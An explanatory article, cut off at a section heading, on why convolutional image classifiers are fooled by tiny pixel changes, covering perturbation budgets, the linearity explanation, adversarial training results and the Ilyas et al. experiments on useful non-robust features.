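# Why convolutional networks seemed to find patterns imperceptible to humans, and whether such features are meaningful

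## What a convolutional network learns and what makes a pattern imperceptible

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. It slides small grids of numbers over an image and combines the results, layer by layer, to produce a label such as "golden retriever". Such networks became dominant in computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet, an early large one, won the yearly competition on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label on 16 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. By 2017 the best entries were below 3 per cent. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), neural networks now match or exceed people on this kind of test.

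Convolutional networks gave the same labels as people, but they appeared to rely partly on evidence that people could not see. From 2013 onwards, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes work because they alter real regularities in the images that predict the label but that people do not use.

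### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. Much of this research relies on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The network receives only these numbers, so viewing distance and screen glare, which affect what a person sees, do not affect its input.

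A filter is a small grid of weights. Here is one that responds to vertical edges, with a patch of a grey image that is dark on the left and lighter on the right:

```
filter          patch
-1  0  1        10  10  10  90  90  90
-1  0  1        10  10  10  90  90  90
-1  0  1        10  10  10  90  90  90
```

With the filter over the three leftmost columns of the patch, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds the nine products. The left column gives −30 and the right column +30, so the total is 0. One step to the right, the left column still gives −30 but the right column gives +270, for a total of 240. The next step gives 240 again, and the last gives 0. This sliding sum is called convolution, and its output (0, 240, 240, 0) shows where the edge lies. The network uses the same nine weights across the whole image, so the filter responds to a vertical edge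 wherever it occurs.

If every 90 in the patch becomes 13, a person would struggle to see the edge, but the filter returns 9 instead of 240. A later layer can multiply this weak response.

A convolutional layer applies many filters at once. The network then usually sets negative responses to zero, because without a step like this a stack of layers would be equivalent to one large weighted sum. Pooling shrinks the response maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps. One number in the second layer of 3 by 3 filters depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the image, and one in the third layer on a 7 by 7 patch. Pooling makes the patch grow faster. Finally, the network computes a weighted sum of its last internal numbers for each class and picks the class with the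 highest total.

A convolutional network learns its filters during training. Its weights start out random, and the training procedure repeatedly compares the network's answers on many images with the labels, computes a penalty (the loss) for the mismatch, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the answers and labels, so the network can lower it by using any cue that correlates with the label, not only features of the animal such as its tail or ears. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give an example from bird photographs. Hummingbirds often appear next to a feeder, so a feeder predicts the label "hummingbird", although it has no influence on the bird's species. When the researchers mapped the pixels to which a trained network's answer was most sensitive,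 the maps included areas outside the bird.

### Features, units and concepts

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from an image to a real number. How furry an image looks is a feature in this sense, and so is the average brightness of its top left corner. The definition is very permissive, and what narrows it down is usefulness. Take a task with two classes, say cats and trucks, and write the label *y* as +1 for a cat and −1 for a truck. Shift the feature *f* so that it averages zero over all images. Then *f* is useful to degree ρ if

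$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho,\qquad \rho>0,$$

where the average runs over images *x* and labels *y* from the data distribution *D*. If furriness averages +0.3 on cats and −0.3 on trucks, and the two are equally common, its usefulness is 0.3. A faint regularity in the pixels with the same averages would score 0.3 too, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer one to the other.

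A unit is a single number inside the network, such as the response of one filter at one position. Every unit computes a feature, since its value depends only on the image, but the network may represent other features as weighted mixtures of many units, or not at all. Ilyas and colleagues treat the units just before the final weighted sum as the features a network has learned. This is mathematically convenient, but other units could be chosen. The definition of a feature leaves open whether it is also a concept, as "fur" is for a person.

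### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

A pattern can be imperceptible because it is too faint to see. Vision scientists measure a contrast threshold, which *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* describes as the contrast a person needs to detect a simple striped pattern at a given level of performance. A brightness step from 120 to 121 in a photograph of foliage is well below this threshold. The threshold varies, however. People notice a given change more readily on a flat area than on a textured one, and are less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) used measurements from 18 studies to model how sensitivity varies with colour, size, brightness and position in the field of view, among other factors.

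A pattern can be too fine for human vision even if its contrast is strong. Fineness is measured as spatial frequency, in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function* reports that human sensitivity usually peaks at 2 to 6 cycles per degree and drops off on both sides. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, used a display that slid nearer to and further from the viewer and found a limit of up to 94 pixels per degree, higher than earlier estimates. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels, 224 across, therefore looks plain grey as a thumbnail two degrees wide, where it has 112 pixels per degree. Enlarged to ten degrees, it has about 22 pixels per degree, and anyone with normal sight can see the squares.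 The network receives the same 150,528 numbers at both sizes.

Some patterns are **visible but unnoticed or unused**. Anyone can see the hummingbird feeder, but a person naming the bird either overlooks it or disregards it. People can ignore an object's surface texture in the same way.

Raising the contrast would reveal a faint pattern and enlarging the image would reveal a fine one, but somebody would have to point out an unused pattern and say what it predicts. Writers on the subject often fail to separate these meanings. Ilyas and colleagues call their features "imperceptible" in one place and "incomprehensible to humans" in another, yet a person may see a pattern clearly and not know what it means. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized similarly loose wording. They distinguished changes that nobody can tell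 from the original, changes that merely preserve the content (viewers may still accept a pirated boxing match that has been visibly cropped), and inputs that only have to look unsuspicious. They observed that much of the literature implied its changes were hard to perceive, although the changes in more recent papers were usually large enough to see.

### Perturbations and their budgets

A perturbation is a change made to an image, and researchers set a limit on its size, written ε (epsilon). The most common kind of limit applies to each colour value separately. With ε = 8/255, every value may move by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move by the full amount at once. The usual limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel,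 2026) uses both to compare 186 networks. Another kind of limit applies to the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each value. For CIFAR-10 it is usually 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that allows only about 2.3 steps per value, but an attacker may also concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example strictly, as an altered image that the network misclassifies. The altered image must be within a stated distance of an original that the network classifies correctly, and both must belong to the same true class. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, but only the strict definition is relevant to imperceptible patterns.

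Neither definition mentions what people can see, and a budget is at best a proxy for it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that a distance computed from AlexNet's internal responses correlated closely (0.94) with people's judgements of adversarial images. Even an untrained network gave a better measure than the summed-squares distance. *RAID* (2025), a test set with budgets of 8/255 and up, explicitly avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible.

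Redgrave and Czajka tested 330 people. Each participant looked at 50 bird photographs, ten originals and four altered versions of each, at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and had to pick out the altered ones. They almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but caught the majority from 4/255 and more than 80 per cent at 8/255. They knew there was something to find and had seen samples beforehand, so a casual viewer would presumably catch less. In an earlier and smaller study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals with altered versions on a three-point scale, where 2 meant "perceptible but not annoying". Their average rating stayed under 2 for budgets up to 8. This is weaker evidence of invisibility than it looks, because an average a little below 2 is compatible with most raters having seen something. *SCOOTER* (2025) reports that people easily told images altered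 without a size cap from authentic ones, although earlier papers had called the changes imperceptible.

So much of what researchers call imperceptible is visible to people who look for it. The puzzle remains, because ordinary networks fail under much smaller changes to the image. On the same collection of bird photographs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 named the species correctly 73.7 per cent of the time. Under attack at 1/255, the level that people almost always missed, its accuracy was 0.15 per cent, worse than guessing among the 200 species.

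### Standard and robust models

A standard model is a network that has trained on ordinary images. A robust model has gone through adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

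The inner problem, the attack, is to find the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss *L* as large as possible for a given image. The program computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value a small step in that direction, brings any that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats. The outer problem is ordinary training of the weights θ on the altered image with its correct label. Relying on a cue that a small perturbation can reverse now increases the loss more than it reduces it, so the network learns not to use that cue.

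Redgrave and Czajka trained both kinds of model on the bird photographs, with a training budget of 8/255 for the robust one. The figures are the percentage of test images that each ResNet-50 network classified correctly:

| Attack budget | Share of colour range | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 73.7 | 34.6 |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 0.15 | 27.8 |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 0.0 | 22.2 |
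| 4/255 | 1.6% | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Making this network robust cut its accuracy on untouched images by more than half. Telling 200 bird species apart is unusually hard, and the loss is typically smaller. Bunzel finds that robust networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255) than standard networks of the same or a closely related design. The method has also improved. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, while the most robust network in Bunzel's tally reaches 75 per cent, with 94 per cent on clean images. We would expect the remaining gap if standard models get part of their accuracy from cues that adversarial training takes away, but the gap does not prove that they do. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust training requires a considerably larger network, and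 some of the loss may just reflect a harder task.

Robust models don't classify images exactly as people do either. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched the participants' choices 67 per cent of the time, while participants matched one another 81 per cent of the time. Because the images were designed to be contentious, these figures are little guide to how often robust classifiers and people would disagree on everyday photographs.

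Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how attackers exploit this by training their own substitute network, building an adversarial example against it, and sending that example to the target. The reason transfer works is one of the main clues to where the patterns come from.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on, for example when the new ones are taken in a different place or with different equipment. A network that has come to rely on feeders in garden photographs will do worse on hummingbirds in a forest, even though no attacker has altered the images. A perturbation of 8/255 is far too small to hide a feeder, so a cue can be robust in the technical sense and still have nothing to do with the bird.

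## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a different answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They turned the training procedure round, holding the weights of a trained network fixed and adjusting the image. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l* of their choice, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network *f* answer *l*:

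$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all *m* pixel values within their rescaled range of 0 to 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers used a standard optimisation routine to minimise both the size of the change and the network's distance from the answer *l*. They varied the balance between the two until they had a small change that still produced *l*.

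The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The search also worked on QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, and on small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. One network still got about half the digits right when the researchers added random noise so strong that people could hardly read them, but adversarial changes a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero.

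To test for transfer, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had layers of different sizes. The figures are the percentage of test digits that each network got wrong:

| Change to the digits | Average size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, made for A | 0.06 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
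| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial, made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At its original size, the perturbation made for network A harmed network C only slightly more than noise did. The 43 per cent figure comes from a change of about 25 brightness steps, which is not subtle. None of the three networks was convolutional. The only evidence about convolutional networks was a first impression, from AlexNet, that they might behave similarly.

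Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of image space, so rare that random sampling almost never finds them, even though there is one near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but can be found arbitrarily close to any point. This would explain how a network could do well on a test set and still misclassify slightly altered versions of nearly every image in it. They said they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

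### A sum of many small terms

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, meaning they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. They rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, as well as earlier speculation that blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

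Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A classifier has ten inputs and ten weights:

```
input     2  -1   3  -2   2   2   1  -4   5   1
weight   -1  -1   1  -1   1  -1   1   1  -1   1
```

The ten products add up to −3, which the classifier converts into a probability of 5 per cent for the class. Raising each input by 0.5 where its weight is positive and lowering it by 0.5 where its weight is negative increases every product by 0.5. The sum therefore rises by 5, to 2, and the probability becomes 88 per cent.

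In general, if *w* is the list of weights and η the perturbation, the new sum is the old one plus *w*·η. Within a budget of ε per input, the most damaging choice is to move every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

where *n* is now the number of inputs and *m* the average size of a weight. The budget per input does not shrink as inputs are added, but the effect on the sum grows in proportion to *n*.

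A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 inputs. In a simple example, a model computes a weighted sum of these inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by one brightness step, 1/255. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. When the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.015 because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

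| Image | Inputs | Shift, matched signs | Typical shift, random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 55 |
| 224 by 224 photograph | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |

In a two-class classifier like Karpathy's, a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds in favour of a class by about 365, which would take its probability from 1 per cent to 79 per cent. Pockets aren't needed to explain why random noise had so little effect in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, because noise of the same size almost never has the right signs.

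Having many inputs doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. Doubling the width and height of every image by repeating pixels, and giving each copy a quarter of the original weight, leaves the classifier's scores unchanged. The same maximum change per pixel also shifts those scores by as much as before, because the smaller weights offset the larger number of inputs. Fragility depends on the sum of the absolute weights relative to the scores that ordinary images produce. A classifier is fragile when positive and negative contributions largely cancel on ordinary images, because a perturbation matched to the weights makes all the contributions push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, because the classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

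### From a sum to a deep network

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but it is built largely from them, and the step that sets negative responses to zero leaves positive ones unchanged. Near a given image, then, the whole network may behave roughly like a single sum. Its effective weights are the gradient, a list that gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss *J* would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that takes one step, the fast gradient sign method:

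$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Their best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network of the time, labelled correctly. They changed each colour value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, equivalent to one brightness step in the original file. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon", although the two photographs look the same to a person.

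Such a crude attack rarely failed, although it should have failed often if networks were highly irregular near ordinary images. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87 per cent of the test images after one step and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97 per cent. On MNIST, a non-convolutional network mislabelled 89 per cent, although there each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. People can still read digits altered this much, but they can see the change.

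Goodfellow and colleagues also increased ε gradually for one MNIST digit and plotted the network's score for each class. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. At least for this digit, adversarial examples don't seem to be confined to isolated pockets. Another experiment tested whether matching the signs mattered. The researchers trained one network on digits with a random change of plus or minus ε to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86 per cent of adversarial digits. A network trained on adversarial digits with changes of the same size misclassified 18 per cent.

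Depth can increase the effect of a small change, because each layer may enlarge the change it receives. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated an upper limit on this enlargement for each of AlexNet's eight layers. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. The actual enlargement may be far smaller, so this high limit does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would have ruled them out.

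### The same weakness without convolution

Karpathy trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, with no filters or intermediate layers. He shrank 1.2 million photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and gave each of the 1,000 classes its own list of 12,288 weights. The gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels is that class's list of weights, so an attack requires no search. When Karpathy added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to a photograph, the classifier labeled it "goldfish", although the picture looked almost the same.

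The classifier was right only 3 per cent of the time, so it was easy to fool. Linear classifiers that work well on easier tasks are better evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Their attack raised it to 99 per cent, again with the large MNIST budget. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled linear digit classifiers in 2013, but did not conclude that depth was unnecessary for the weakness. Because linear classifiers share the weakness, neither convolution nor depth is its cause.

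How easily a linear classifier can be fooled also depends on how strongly its training penalises large weights. Karpathy compared classifiers trained with different penalties. A strong penalty gave smooth weights that resembled blurry pictures of the class, and an attacker had to change the photograph noticeably to fool the classifier, but its accuracy was only 1.6 per cent. A weaker penalty gave 3 per cent accuracy, but the weights were noisier and the classifier was easier to fool. With a very weak penalty, accuracy was 2.8 per cent, and practically invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100 per cent confidence.

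Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored example. It mislabelled 55 per cent of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in these errors was 1.2 per cent, against 61 per cent on untouched digits. It generalised poorly, and the deeper versions they tried to build to resist attack could not fit their training data. The researchers concluded that the linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

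### What the sum leaves unexplained

The arithmetic shows how a small change can alter an answer, but it does not by itself explain why a second network, with different weights, should give the same wrong answer. If the two networks' weights were unrelated, their signs would be too, and a perturbation matched to one network would affect the other little more than random noise would.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this problem and added the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested it by attacking a deep network for MNIST and showing the altered digits to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the deep network and the RBF network. Both figures are far above chance, since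 there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The deep network's higher agreement with the linear classifier supports the hypothesis, but some of the agreement may simply reflect that a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, whatever the classifier. The researchers also said that linear resemblance did not account for all the shared mistakes.

They also showed that averaging several networks does not remove the weakness. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Digits altered to fool only one of the twelve still fooled the whole group 88 per cent of the time, so the errors can't just be quirks of a single training run.

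Goodfellow and colleagues argued that separately trained networks arrive at similar weights because learning algorithms generalise, so different samples of the same data lead to roughly the same classifier. This shifts the question from the network to the data, where later researchers looked for signals that predict the label and that every network would therefore learn.

The linear argument also doesn't show whether the altered quantities mean anything, because the sum is the same whether the weights track something real in photographs or nothing at all. An untrained classifier with 150,528 weights, each set to +0.01 or −0.01 by coin toss, would have its score shift by the same 5.9 under a perturbation matched to those weights. Looking at the weights doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the best perturbation for turning 3s into 7s as an image and remarked that people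 would not readily recognise any connection with the two digits, yet the classifier with those weights was right more than 98 per cent of the time. Karpathy's noisy weights also performed better than his smooth ones, so some of the apparent noise may have been useful, although he made no systematic comparison.

The number of pixels also cannot explain why robust models withstand much larger perturbations than standard models, since both have the same number of inputs and the same largely linear parts. Goodfellow and colleagues had anticipated this. A network with at least one hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not favor such a function. Vulnerability thus depends on which weights training selects. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features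 in Superposition* that the field still cannot explain, in terms of a network's internal representations, why particular perturbations succeed and transfer. They propose overlap between features as part of the answer.

### How robust image models are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also records the results of any stronger attacks that outsiders find. An ordinarily trained network on its CIFAR-10 list classifies 94.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. The table shows the leading robust networks, using data from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes instead of ten) and from Bunzel for ImageNet. Data on the best standard networks also come from Bunzel.

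| Images | Budget | Robust network, under attack | Same network, untouched images | Best standard network, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The 75 per cent that Bunzel gives as the CIFAR-10 record was measured with AutoAttack, and RobustBench reports that a stronger attack reduced that network's accuracy to 73.1 per cent. The ImageNet leader uses the same add-on, so its figure could also be a little high, but Reznik and colleagues give 62.3 per cent, on a sample of 1,000 images, for a network of the same design without the add-on. Both networks are transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. The better of the two convolutional networks in their study reached 60.1 per cent.

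Progress on these lists has slowed. In July 2026 Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader with the help of 300 million synthetic images and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also trained hundreds of other networks, varying the network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it applies to one family of convolutional networks and one training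 method, so a better method could change the prediction.

Training on a larger number of ordinary images does not reliably help either, even against milder disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, the least affected model was trained on 142 million images and failed 9.6 per cent of the time. Four models trained on 22 billion images failed between 17 and 38 per cent of the time. The models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

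Bartoldson and colleagues asked why their curve levelled off below 100 per cent. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network, and judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not them. Still, a budget of 8/255 on such small images can evidently change what people see, so imperceptible patterns do not explain some of the network's remaining errors. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5 per cent and people an estimated 96.5 per cent.

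## Evidence that imperceptible patterns carry real information

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, distinguish two ways a small perturbation can change a network's answer. In the first, the network may give a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the label in new images, for instance because of a coincidence in its training set. Better training might remove this weakness. In the second, the quantity does predict the label, and the attacker changes it so that it predicts the wrong one. A network that stops using such a quantity will lose accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues built sets of training images that should give different results in the two cases.

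### Useful and robust features

A feature *f* is useful, as before, if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if this link with the label survives the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but the worst perturbation reverses the link:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{robustly useful:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0\\
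\text{useful, non-robust:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\ \text{ but }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]<0
\end{aligned}$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and "inf" is the lowest value *y*·*f* can reach within that set. The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image. The researchers rescale all features to a variance of 1, because otherwise multiplying a feature by a thousand would make it look a thousand times more useful.

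Two invented cues for telling cats (+1) from trucks (−1) illustrate the definitions. Cue A, which might be visible furriness, averages +1 on cats and −1 on trucks, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 within each class. Cue B, a faint regularity in the pixels, averages +0.01 on cats and −0.01 on trucks, with a spread of 0.005. The cues are independent, follow bell curves, and the classes are equally common. A classifier answers "cat" when its total is positive, and an attacker can shift each cue by up to 0.02 towards the wrong class. The figures are the percentage of images that the classifier gets right:

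| Classifier | Ordinary images | After a shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue A alone | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Cue B alone | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Best weighted sum, A + 400B | 98.7 | 8.8 |

Cue B's values are a hundred times smaller than cue A's, but B is the better predictor. Its class averages lie two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for A. After rescaling, B has a usefulness of 0.89 and A has 0.71. The shift moves a typical cat's B value from +0.01 to −0.01, which is typical for a truck, so B's worst-case score is −0.89. A's worst-case score is 0.69, down only slightly from 0.71.

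The weighted sum that makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary images weights each cue by its average divided by the square of its spread, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 400. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce this sum. After the shift, the large weight on B makes the classifier misclassify more than nine in ten images, even though cue A is intact.

The researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out a loophole in the definition. If a fragile quantity that predicts nothing is added to cue A, the combined feature still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile part. This mixture counts as useful and non-robust although it contains no useful fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point and rely on their experiments to rule out such mixtures.

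### Images rebuilt from a robust model's features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should give a more robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can edit such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter:

1. They trained a robust model on CIFAR-10 and, for each training image *x*, computed the list of numbers *g*(*x*) that enters its final weighted sum.
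2. They picked another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. In 1,000 small steps, they adjusted the pixels of this second image to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to *g*(*x*).
4. They gave the resulting image the label of *x*.

The starting image has nothing to do with the label, so anything in it that the robust model ignores should carry no information about the label. This assumes that the adjustments do not disturb the ignored features. For comparison, the researchers built another set in the same way from the features of a standard model. They then trained new networks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The budgets limit the total change, and the figures are percentages correct:

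| Training images | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt from robust model | Standard | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt from standard model | Standard | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the images from the robust model produced a network that withstood almost half of the weaker attacks. Changing only the images made the network less vulnerable, so its design and training method cannot fully account for its vulnerability. The images from the standard model mostly looked like the random starting images, so a person would say that their labels were wrong, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly. New networks of a different design gave similar results, so the images were not just a code for the original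 model's weights.

The filter was far from perfect. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with limits on how much an attack could change each colour value. At a limit of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images reached 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack, against 3.7 per cent for a standard model. At 8/255 it reached only 2.0 per cent, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6 per cent. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the predictions of other networks trained the same way, which suggests that they altered features in the data and did not just exploit one network's quirks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. A new network may still use images differently from a robust model, even when they are restricted to what the robust model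 uses.

### Images with the wrong labels

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the visible content was useless or misleading:

1. They trained a standard ResNet-50.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces every class with the next one in the list.
3. In 100 small steps, they perturbed the image so that the ResNet-50 would assign it to the target class.
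4. They replaced the true label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In the new training set, a picture that anyone would call a dog might have the label "cat". The total change was at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10. It was at most 3 for restricted ImageNet, which sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, a total of 3 is about two brightness steps per colour value. The new networks classified the following percentages of ordinary test images correctly:

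| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed-rule labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes are dogs. If every class has the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. The fixed-rule training set did little to favour that answer, since only the insect pictures, about a tenth of the total, were labelled "dog". But the ImageNet scores still depend heavily on the dog images, so the CIFAR-10 scores are better evidence.

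Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with the fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also reports such features in medical images.

If the perturbations had changed only features that are useless on real photographs, the new network would have learned to rely on those features and done no better than guessing. It did better, so at least some of the features the perturbations changed predict the right label on new, unaltered images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a different, geometric account of the same experiment.

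### Why the fixed rule is the stricter test

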